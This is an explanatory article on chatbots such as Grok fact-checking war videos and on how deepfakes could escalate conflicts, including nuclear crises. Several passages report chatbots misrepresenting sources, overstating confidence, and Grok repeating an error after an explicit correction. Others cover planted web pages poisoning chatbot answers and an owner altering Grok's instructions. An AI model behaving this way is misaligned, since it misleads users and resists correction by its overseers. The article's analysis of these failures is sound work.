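Grok looks much better in a larger study of ordinary requests. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collected English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot on X, from February to September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check? True!* that a later version of the study counts 1,555,275 requests. On a sample of 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent).

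By that measure, Grok was almost as good as another professional. The result depends somewhat on the sample, since an earlier version with 100 posts found a wider gap, 54.5 percent against 64 percent. Agreement rates also don't show how serious a disagreement is, so two professionals differing over how misleading a half-true claim is can count the same as a chatbot placing a fire in the wrong country.

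Most of these requests are also unlike questions about war footage. Wack and Warren sampled queries to Grok from January and February 2026 and found that 89.8 percent of those it answered were about whether a stated claim was true, while only 5 percent were about whether an image or video was authentic. A chatbot that got every authenticity question wrong would lose only about five percentage points from its overall score.

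A claim about how a politician voted can be easy to check because the vote is already on record. A clip posted ten minutes ago may have no fact-check and no searchable original, and its maker may have designed it to match the day's news. Indicator therefore strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single check of conflict imagery, though it suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many questions.

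### Who sees the answers

Grok's answers usually reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes. If each of the 312 airport replies had drawn 44 views, together they would have had about 14,000, compared with 6.8 million for the video. Replies under such a popular post may have drawn more views, but most people who saw the video probably still didn't see an answer.

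Human corrections reach more people but cover few of the posts that users ask about. In the 2025 sample, only 4.9 percent of queried posts received any Community Note, including notes that X never displayed. Among posts about war, 7.1 percent did. In Wack and Warren's newer sample, 3.3 percent of queried posts had a displayed note, and only 5.7 percent of those notes were visible before the first question to Grok. Almost all the posts people ask about therefore lack the kind of help Grok had with the airport video.

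Community Notes also offers little help to someone who doubts real footage. Of the queried posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming queried posts, but X could not display any of them under its own rules. A note can correct a post that calls a genuine video fake, but can't appear under the video itself to confirm that it is real.

### Errors in the 2026 war

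On 28 February 2026, the first day of the new war with Iran, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, a report by Ireland's public broadcaster. On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged users to check posts with Grok.

Grok gave three different origins for one genuine video of the bombed school in Minab. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that on 1 March Grok attributed the video to a 2014 attack in Pakistan, then told other users it was from Kabul in 2021, and later that day correctly placed it in Minab. When a user asked for proof of the Pakistani origin, Grok linked to an old NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video.

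Grok also made mistakes that a human correction did not fix. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a real video showed fires burning in drainage canals along a street. Grok said it showed a 2017 wildfire in California. Users added a note to its reply, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, publicly told it to revise its answer based on the note, but Grok repeated that the clip was from California. A note can improve a chatbot's answers, as in the airport case, but the chatbot may still repeat an error after being given a correction.

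The errors included both accepting false claims and rejecting real images. Full Fact found in *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) that Grok had accepted a video of a fire in Scotland as the result of an Iranian attack, but had labelled a real photograph of the same fire as AI-generated.

Other chatbots made similar mistakes. From February, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was investigating, just before it published its findings. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. All three companies' chatbots accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Full Fact didn't say how many questions it had asked, so the errors don't give a failure rate.

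OpenAI objected that the testers had used a developer connection and supplied links to posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google's retest is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles breaking news, because by then it could find Full Fact's published articles. Full Fact also repeated its questions after publication, and several answers improved, but Grok still called the human chain real.

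### Tests with uploaded video

In a test for NewsGuard reported in *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false stories with Sora. They uploaded the videos to chatbots with and without Sora's visible logo, and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". The table shows how often each chatbot failed to identify a video as AI-made.

| Chatbot | Logo removed | Logo visible |
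|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

ChatGPT and Gemini claimed that news sources supported a fake video of an American immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. The chatbots rarely mentioned that they couldn't reliably detect AI content.

Even if Grok had never mistaken a real video for AI, its failure to flag a clip would have raised the odds that the clip was real by a factor of only about 1.05 (100 divided by 95). For Gemini the factor would be about 1.3. These are upper limits, because the test included no real videos and so did not measure false alarms. NewsGuard also counted refusals to answer as failures, although "I can't tell" would often be the best answer.

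Chatbots' performance may have changed since January, because companies replace their models every few months. In September, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). A single photograph can't establish which chatbot is best. A more useful test would give current models a mix of real and fake clips in the first hour of an attack, before anyone published a correction.

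### Notes that AI now writes

AI can do better when it has time to research a post and people review the result. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a system that searched the web and X and wrote 1,614 Community Notes over three months. Raters with differing political views found its notes more helpful than human notes on the same posts, though helpfulness is not quite the same as accuracy.

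X's own AI writer, which uses two versions of Grok, produced 52 percent of the Community Notes the platform displayed in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Human raters still decide which notes appear. The total number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86 percent since AI writers joined in September 2025.

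This makes it harder to treat a note as an independent check on Grok. Users who ask Grok about a post help bring it to the attention of the AI writer, which may draft a note with a Grok model. Grok may then cite that note as evidence. Raters can prevent this by rejecting a bad note, but they need evidence that the model either lacked or misread.

Chatbots may also be reducing the human fact-checking they depend on. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared Community Notes activity after Grok's launch with a projection of the earlier trend. Requests, contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below the projection within three months. The result depends on whether the earlier trend would have continued without Grok.

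### How deceivers could use chatbots

The person who posted the fake airport video insisted that it was real and challenged viewers to check it with Grok. He tagged Grok himself and got the reply that the video was "likely fabricated". The challenge still did him almost no harm and made him look confident, and many viewers would have seen the challenge without reading Grok's reply.

Inconsistent answers also let people choose the one they want. If each answer had an independent 31 percent chance of accepting the airport video, someone who asked five times would have an 84 percent chance of getting at least one such answer to screenshot. People can use the same method to discredit genuine evidence. In 2025, people questioned a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles, and ChatGPT told some of them that it was fake. Farid's team later authenticated the photograph.

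A chatbot's error can do more harm when it is consistent, because people who ask separately may take the matching answers as confirmation. In August 2025, without anyone having to manipulate it, Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as one of a Yemeni child from 2018. The answer spread widely, RTÉ reports, and people accused a French lawmaker of disinformation for sharing the authentic news photograph.

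Deceivers can also plant web pages for chatbots to find. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 570 prompts and found that they repeated false stories from Russian-affiliated websites in about a third of their responses, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a network of 167 sites posing as local news outlets. The KGB used an Indian newspaper in much the same way for its AIDS story. Planted pages should be most effective for claims about an obscure village or a very recent strike, where a search may find little else. No well-documented case yet exists of such a page changing a chatbot's verdict on a war video.

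The owner of a chatbot can influence its answers much more directly. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, which its maker, xAI, blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. Two months later, xAI itself updated the instructions so that Grok would treat media viewpoints as biased. Musk has also publicly criticised Grok's choice of sources. Angie Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, warned that assistants can give biased answers after people change the assistants' instructions, Dawn reported.

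Musk's SpaceX launches satellites for the American military, which fought in the Iran war. There is no public evidence that anyone altered Grok's answers to favour the United States, and its errors about real footage are easier to explain as poor guesses. But a chatbot's owner who wanted to favour one side could change its answers for every user at once, without making any fake videos.

### What a fast answer is worth

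The case for chatbots is strongest when people would otherwise get no answer. Grok's median response time in early 2026 was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Grok gave about thirty answers for every queried post with a displayed note. More than half of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in languages other than English, and fact-checkers often cover those languages less thoroughly.

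Correct answers can also change minds. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party.

Grok has sometimes been suitably cautious. In June 2025 a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that they consistently described the claim as unverified. Getting an answer like that within a minute could stop someone from sharing a rumour, even though it doesn't settle whether the rumour is true.

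Chatbots also help human fact-checkers reach people who would never visit their websites. During the first 40 days of the 2026 war, Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of those answers were right, but Stanford researchers found that good, curated evidence improved chatbots' fact-checking more than reasoning or ordinary web search did. Some fact-checkers are hard for chatbots to cite because they block the software that AI companies use to read websites. In a global survey, 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked it, and another 22.6 percent didn't know whether they did.

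## How synthetic video could escalate a conflict

A leader who thinks missiles are on their way may not have even a minute to wait for a chatbot to check a video. A fake that reached such a leader could make a war larger or more intense, whether or not anyone wanted that. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published in 2025 by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer divide escalation into three kinds. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised action. Fakes could contribute to all three. For example, a propagandist who only wanted to embarrass an enemy general might provoke a retaliation that neither government had planned.

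### Four routes to escalation

A fake video can mislead a leader or the analysts who brief the leader, or it can anger the public the leader answers to. A leader who knows how good fakes have become may also reject a genuine message.

| Route | Conditions it needs | Checks that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader believes a false attack or order | The fake fits the leader's fears and arrives before better evidence, when the decision seems unable to wait | Radar and satellites; officers on the spot; a call to the supposed attacker |
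| Public anger forces a leader's hand | The fake spreads faster than the rebuttal, and restraint would cost the leader politically | Quick denials that people trust; private contact with the enemy |
| False material enters intelligence assessments | Analysts lose track of where it came from, or mistake copies for separate reports | Records of each source; access to the original; outside inspectors |
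| A leader dismisses a genuine warning or offer as fake | The two sides distrust each other, and the message comes through a channel that others could imitate | Authenticated channels; trusted intermediaries; visible actions that match the message |

Each of these routes can fail at several points, so a fake video will rarely escalate a conflict by itself. But in a fast crisis between governments that have stopped talking, the checks can fail together, because a leader may have no time to verify the video, no second source to compare it with and nobody on the other side to call.

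### A nuclear reminder on Twitter

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered on Twitter that the story was entirely fictitious.

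The story had no video, and it attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office that May. Asif could have asked his own diplomats or intelligence officers about it, but he seems to have believed it because it fit his view of Israel.

There is no sign that either country moved any forces. A minister can post a tweet alone, but putting nuclear weapons on alert involves many other people, any of whom might ask where the threat came from. Israel could also deny the story immediately. The case shows that a senior official can react publicly to a crude fake, but giving a military order because of one would be a much bigger step.

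### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians told him they could not find the missiles on their radar or telescopes. Petrov also couldn't see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

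Bayes' rule shows why his other evidence mattered so much. Suppose an officer starts the night believing the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. The satellites would certainly detect a real attack, but they raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 percent. If radar would miss a real attack 5 percent of the time, an empty radar screen lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent.

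Now suppose the officer already thought an attack had a 1 in 100 chance. The same alarm would raise that estimate to 91 percent, and the empty radar screen would lower it only to about 34 percent. A fake video could therefore be dangerous without fooling any radar, by making an officer more fearful before an unrelated sensor fault. A real mobilisation or exchange of fire would probably raise that fear far more than a video would.

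Dumbacher explains that American officials trying to confirm a warning might check social media and foreign news for context, as well as satellite data. A fake clip of an explosion posted in those few minutes could look like independent confirmation.

Petrov's judgement may not have been the only thing that prevented a nuclear war. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for radar to confirm the launches, but nobody knows what they would have done.

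### NATO planners and a fake news report

Unlike Petrov, officers in a NATO experiment in late 2025 reportedly ignored their other evidence. Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* describes experienced war planners working through a crisis in a fictional region. They had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, but also saw a deepfake news video. Under time pressure, they repeatedly disregarded the reports and ordered military action because of the video. This detailed account comes from Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection and made the fakes for the experiment.

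Rauschenbach, who heads the company's public-sector business, doesn't say how many planners took part, how many supported the attack or what the video showed. Rauschenbach mentions no control group that received the same reports without the video, so the account can't show how much difference the video made. People in an exercise may also expect a fight, and they face no real consequences for attacking an imaginary region.

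The experiment was part of NATO's Innovation Continuum, a yearly series of technology trials whose 2025 final event took place in Istanbul in October. Neither of NATO's two published accounts of that event mentions a deepfake test. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) covers secure communications, defences against drones, and uncrewed mine clearance. NATO Communications and Information Agency's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) focuses mainly on cyber defence and networks. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* relies on the company's post, so it is not independent evidence.

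The result is weak evidence against the prediction that fakes alone will rarely mislead commanders who have better sources. Researchers could properly test whether video persuades planners more than an ordinary false report does by showing some teams the video, giving others the same false story in writing, and giving the rest neither.

These planners already had accurate information, and a detector's warning would have been one more report for them to ignore. Forbidding any attack until someone has explained why the video and the reports disagree might help more than the automated detectors that Rauschenbach concludes armed forces need at every level of command.

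### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India began striking targets in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

On 8 May Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, held a news conference. Indian accounts then began sharing a video in which he seemed to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. On 9 May, Chatterjee's (2025) *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* reported that Hany Farid had confirmed the video was a deepfake. The Express Tribune thought the forger had used footage from the 8 May news conference, but NewsMeter's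 *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* traced the footage to December 2024.

The clip soon reached people who weren't following those accounts. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* describes how news organisations reported the supposed admission and later deleted their stories. Their readers had little reason to suspect a fake, since an army's own spokesman is normally a good source on its losses.

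X did little to slow the spread of such material. The Guardian's *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* reports that the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US research group, examined 427 of the most worrying posts about the conflict. Some had almost 10 million views, but only 73 of the 427 carried a warning. These figures cover many kinds of false post, so they don't show how many people saw the Chaudhry deepfake.

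Some people spread false claims openly. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes an Indian account, The Jaipur Dialogues, which told its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury news that harmed India. The Guardian reported that politicians from India's ruling party reposted some fabricated material. Pakistani accounts falsely claimed strikes on Indian military posts. Months later, Pakistani users shared a deepfake of India's army chief admitting the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers, Dawn reported.

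The Chaudhry deepfake would not necessarily have increased the pressure to fight. Indians who believed it might have demanded more strikes, or might have felt that India had already won and could stop. In Pakistan, a humiliating admission could have led people to demand revenge, but commanders knew what they had actually lost.

No government is known to have based a decision on the clip. Pakistan denied losing any aircraft, and India's air force had its own records of the fighting. In the drone and missile attacks that followed, each country was responding to the other's real attacks.

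A fake nuclear order would have been much more dangerous. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* claims that fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated after India struck Nur Khan airbase on 10 May. The article gives no source, so it is weak evidence that the recording existed or that anyone important heard it.

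Even without fakes, an Indian official would have had trouble interpreting Pakistan's statements about nuclear weapons that day. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Asif, who was defence minister again, then said no meeting had taken place and none was planned.

### Forged documents in intelligence reports

Forged paper documents entered intelligence assessments before the Iraq War. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Italian intelligence told other governments that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The claim came from the forgeries, but analysts who received it from several intelligence services could mistake the repeated reports for independent confirmation.

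On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The American government had made many other claims about Iraqi weapons, so the forgery was not the only cause of the war, and exposing it did not prevent the invasion.

The claims in a generated video could spread if one agency described the video in a report and other agencies cited that report. Analysts who had only the description couldn't inspect the video. Similarly, Russian officers' false reports of victories may have become more credible as each headquarters passed them upward.

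AI tools that summarise intelligence could make this worse by removing the details that show where a claim came from. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI in and around nuclear command could create false confidence in what leaders are told. Dumbacher wants intelligence agencies to track the origin of AI-derived information and tell policymakers when material is synthetic. The US agency that analyses satellite images already adds a notice to reports containing machine-generated content.

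### Russia's "dirty bomb" claim

In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, and blame Russia. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build one and that the work was in its "final stage", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). American officials feared Russia wanted a pretext for using a nuclear weapon.

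CSIS's *Six Days in October*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, sets out the official contacts and statements:

| Date | Russia | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Defence minister Sergei Shoigu calls his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts | The United States, Britain and France jointly reject the claim |
| 24 October | General Gerasimov calls his American and British counterparts; Russia writes to the UN | NATO's secretary general warns that Russia may be preparing a false-flag attack |
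| 25 October | The Kremlin's spokesman and the ambassador in Washington repeat the claim | President Biden warns Russia against using a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 26 October | Putin repeats the claim and oversees an annual nuclear drill; Shoigu calls his Indian and Chinese counterparts | India's defence minister tells Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons |
| 27 October | Putin repeats the claim but says Russia has no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine | The US defense secretary warns of a "very significant response" to nuclear use |

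A Russian diplomat at the UN made the last explicit warning on 28 October, and then the campaign abruptly stopped.

Other governments had independent information. The Washington Times (2022) reported that a senior American military official said the United States monitored the matter "very closely on a daily basis". Slovenia said a photograph Russia had published as evidence came from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency and showed smoke detectors. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect the places Russia had named, and in early November the inspectors reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (2022) notes that there was never any evidence for the claim.

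Western governments knew the claim was false, but not why Russia was making it. Biden said he didn't know whether Russia was preparing a false-flag operation. CSIS lists five possible motives: preparing to use a nuclear weapon, threatening Ukraine and its allies, sincerely fearing a dirty bomb, frightening Russians into supporting the war, and distracting from something else. It finds nuclear preparation and sincere fear fairly consistent with the evidence. A deliberate threat fits less well, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces.

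The Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets gives more weight to intimidation. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises her argument that Putin wanted to protect 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops as they withdrew across the Dnipro River. The withdrawal explains why Russia was worried that month, but not why the warnings stopped when they did. They ended on 28 October, and Russia completed its withdrawal from Kherson city only on 11 November, so it gave up the threat before all its troops were safe.

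Drollette also writes that Russia's campaign used deepfakes. Russia didn't need any for the events in the CSIS chronology, because it made its case through ministers, generals and diplomats whom other governments already knew. The officials Shoigu phoned doubted what he told them, but none doubted that he was the one speaking.

If Shoigu really feared a dirty bomb, Western governments dismissed a sincere warning. They avoided making matters worse by replying almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy. CSIS warns that bomber patrols or missile tests, which might have shown resolve, could have convinced a frightened Russian government that an attack was coming.

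### Could a fake start a nuclear war?

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, thinks AI could significantly increase the risk of nuclear escalation. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, he argues that AI lets many more people make misleading content because the tools require so little expertise. He imagines three crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one that begins with a NATO exercise in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In an extract republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, he says that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does.

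The NATO experiment would support that last claim if better evidence confirmed its result, but the known wartime cases are evidence against it. When President Trump saw videos of a burning American aircraft carrier, he asked his generals about them and accepted their answer.

Leaders of nuclear powers also have radar, satellites and intercepted communications that a social media fake can't alter. The Atlantic Council argues that the offensive use of AI doesn't by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* identifies people as the main danger. No known war has started because of a fake alone. Even Gleiwitz only supplied a pretext for an invasion Hitler had already ordered.

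Independent sensors are a good defence against a fake missile attack but much less useful for judging what an enemy intends. Dumbacher worries that a deepfake could lead an American president to mistake a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. Satellites would show real ships and missiles in either case, so the president would have to judge China's intentions from other evidence, including what its leaders seemed to be saying.

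Different sensors can also be wrong at the same time. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never happened. Their crews had misread sonar and radar, and analysts wrongly took intercepted messages as confirmation. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, although the commander at the scene had expressed doubts. A real clash two days earlier had made a second attack easy to believe, even though nobody had forged any evidence of one.

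SIPRI's paper is mainly about military AI systems that help commanders decide what to do. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that such systems can be opaque and push people to act faster, and that an enemy could manipulate the systems into misjudging a threat. If these systems analyse public video, a fake might influence a commander who never watches it. Chernavskikh and Palayer also note that missiles reach a neighbour sooner, so India and Pakistan would have less time to check than the United States and Russia.

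No fake has caused a war, but that is only modest reassurance. Since 2025, AI fakes have circulated in four major conflicts involving nuclear-armed states: the war in Ukraine, the India–Pakistan fighting and the two wars with Iran. Even if fakes had a 10 percent chance of causing serious escalation in each conflict, the chance of seeing no such escalation in any of the four would be about two in three. The more plausible danger is a fake that adds to a real crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and have little time to find out that none is coming.

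### Hotlines and authenticated messages

The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It was designed for written messages, so there was no voice to imitate. A modern system can also sign each message, much as a C2PA camera signs a photograph.

Signatures would help against impostors who contact officials directly. *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*, by the Islamabad researcher Muhammad Ali Baig, describes how someone recently imitated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to seek information from his counterparts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) reports that a Russian prankster reached Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, by posing as the UN secretary-general. The institute presents that call as a deepfake, but a human mimic could have made it too. Requiring a signed message would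 have exposed either kind of impostor.

Signatures can also keep a leader from dismissing a real offer of restraint as a fake, but they can't show that the offer is sincere. In October 2022, they would only have confirmed that the dirty bomb claim came from Shoigu, which was already known.

A hotline also does not help if one side declines to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary, although the two countries had set up a defense telephone link in 2008. At the institute's workshop in Geneva in February 2026, the former Pentagon official David Helvey said that hotlines depend on people who trust each other and already have authority to speak.

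The workshop included an exercise in which four fictional nuclear powers lost internet and military communications after damage to undersea cables. Participants became less able to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. Some tried communicating through social media and public speeches instead, but this caused further distrust. Intermediaries could confirm that a message was real, though they might take too long.

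The institute proposes CATALINK, a global network designed to keep working when other communications fail. The leader of each nuclear-armed state would have a simple, secure device for sending messages over it. CATALINK could prevent some of the confusion seen in the exercise, but governments would have to trust the equipment and practise using it before a crisis.

India and Pakistan have a military hotline, and a call between their directors of military operations on 10 May 2025 led to the ceasefire. They haven't always used such contacts promptly. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which tracked it and didn't retaliate. India didn't publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. Modern Diplomacy suggests that the two countries add a hotline for reporting deepfakes, along with joint fact-checking. A quick message that an order is fake could be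 valuable, but officials are unlikely to agree during a war on whose footage is genuine.

Private messages between governments would do little to calm public anger, because most people would never see them. A leader who learned from them that a video was fake might still face crowds demanding revenge. The leader could publish the enemy's denial, but people who distrust the enemy would have little reason to believe it.

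Dumbacher also proposes giving leaders more time to decide. American and Russian forces are ready to launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles, and a US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. Dumbacher suggests requiring a president to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike, or setting aside time for intelligence officers to check the information behind the decision. The United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack, so it can put accuracy before speed. Pakistan has a smaller arsenal and a nuclear-armed neighbour, and its leaders may fear losing their weapons if they wait.
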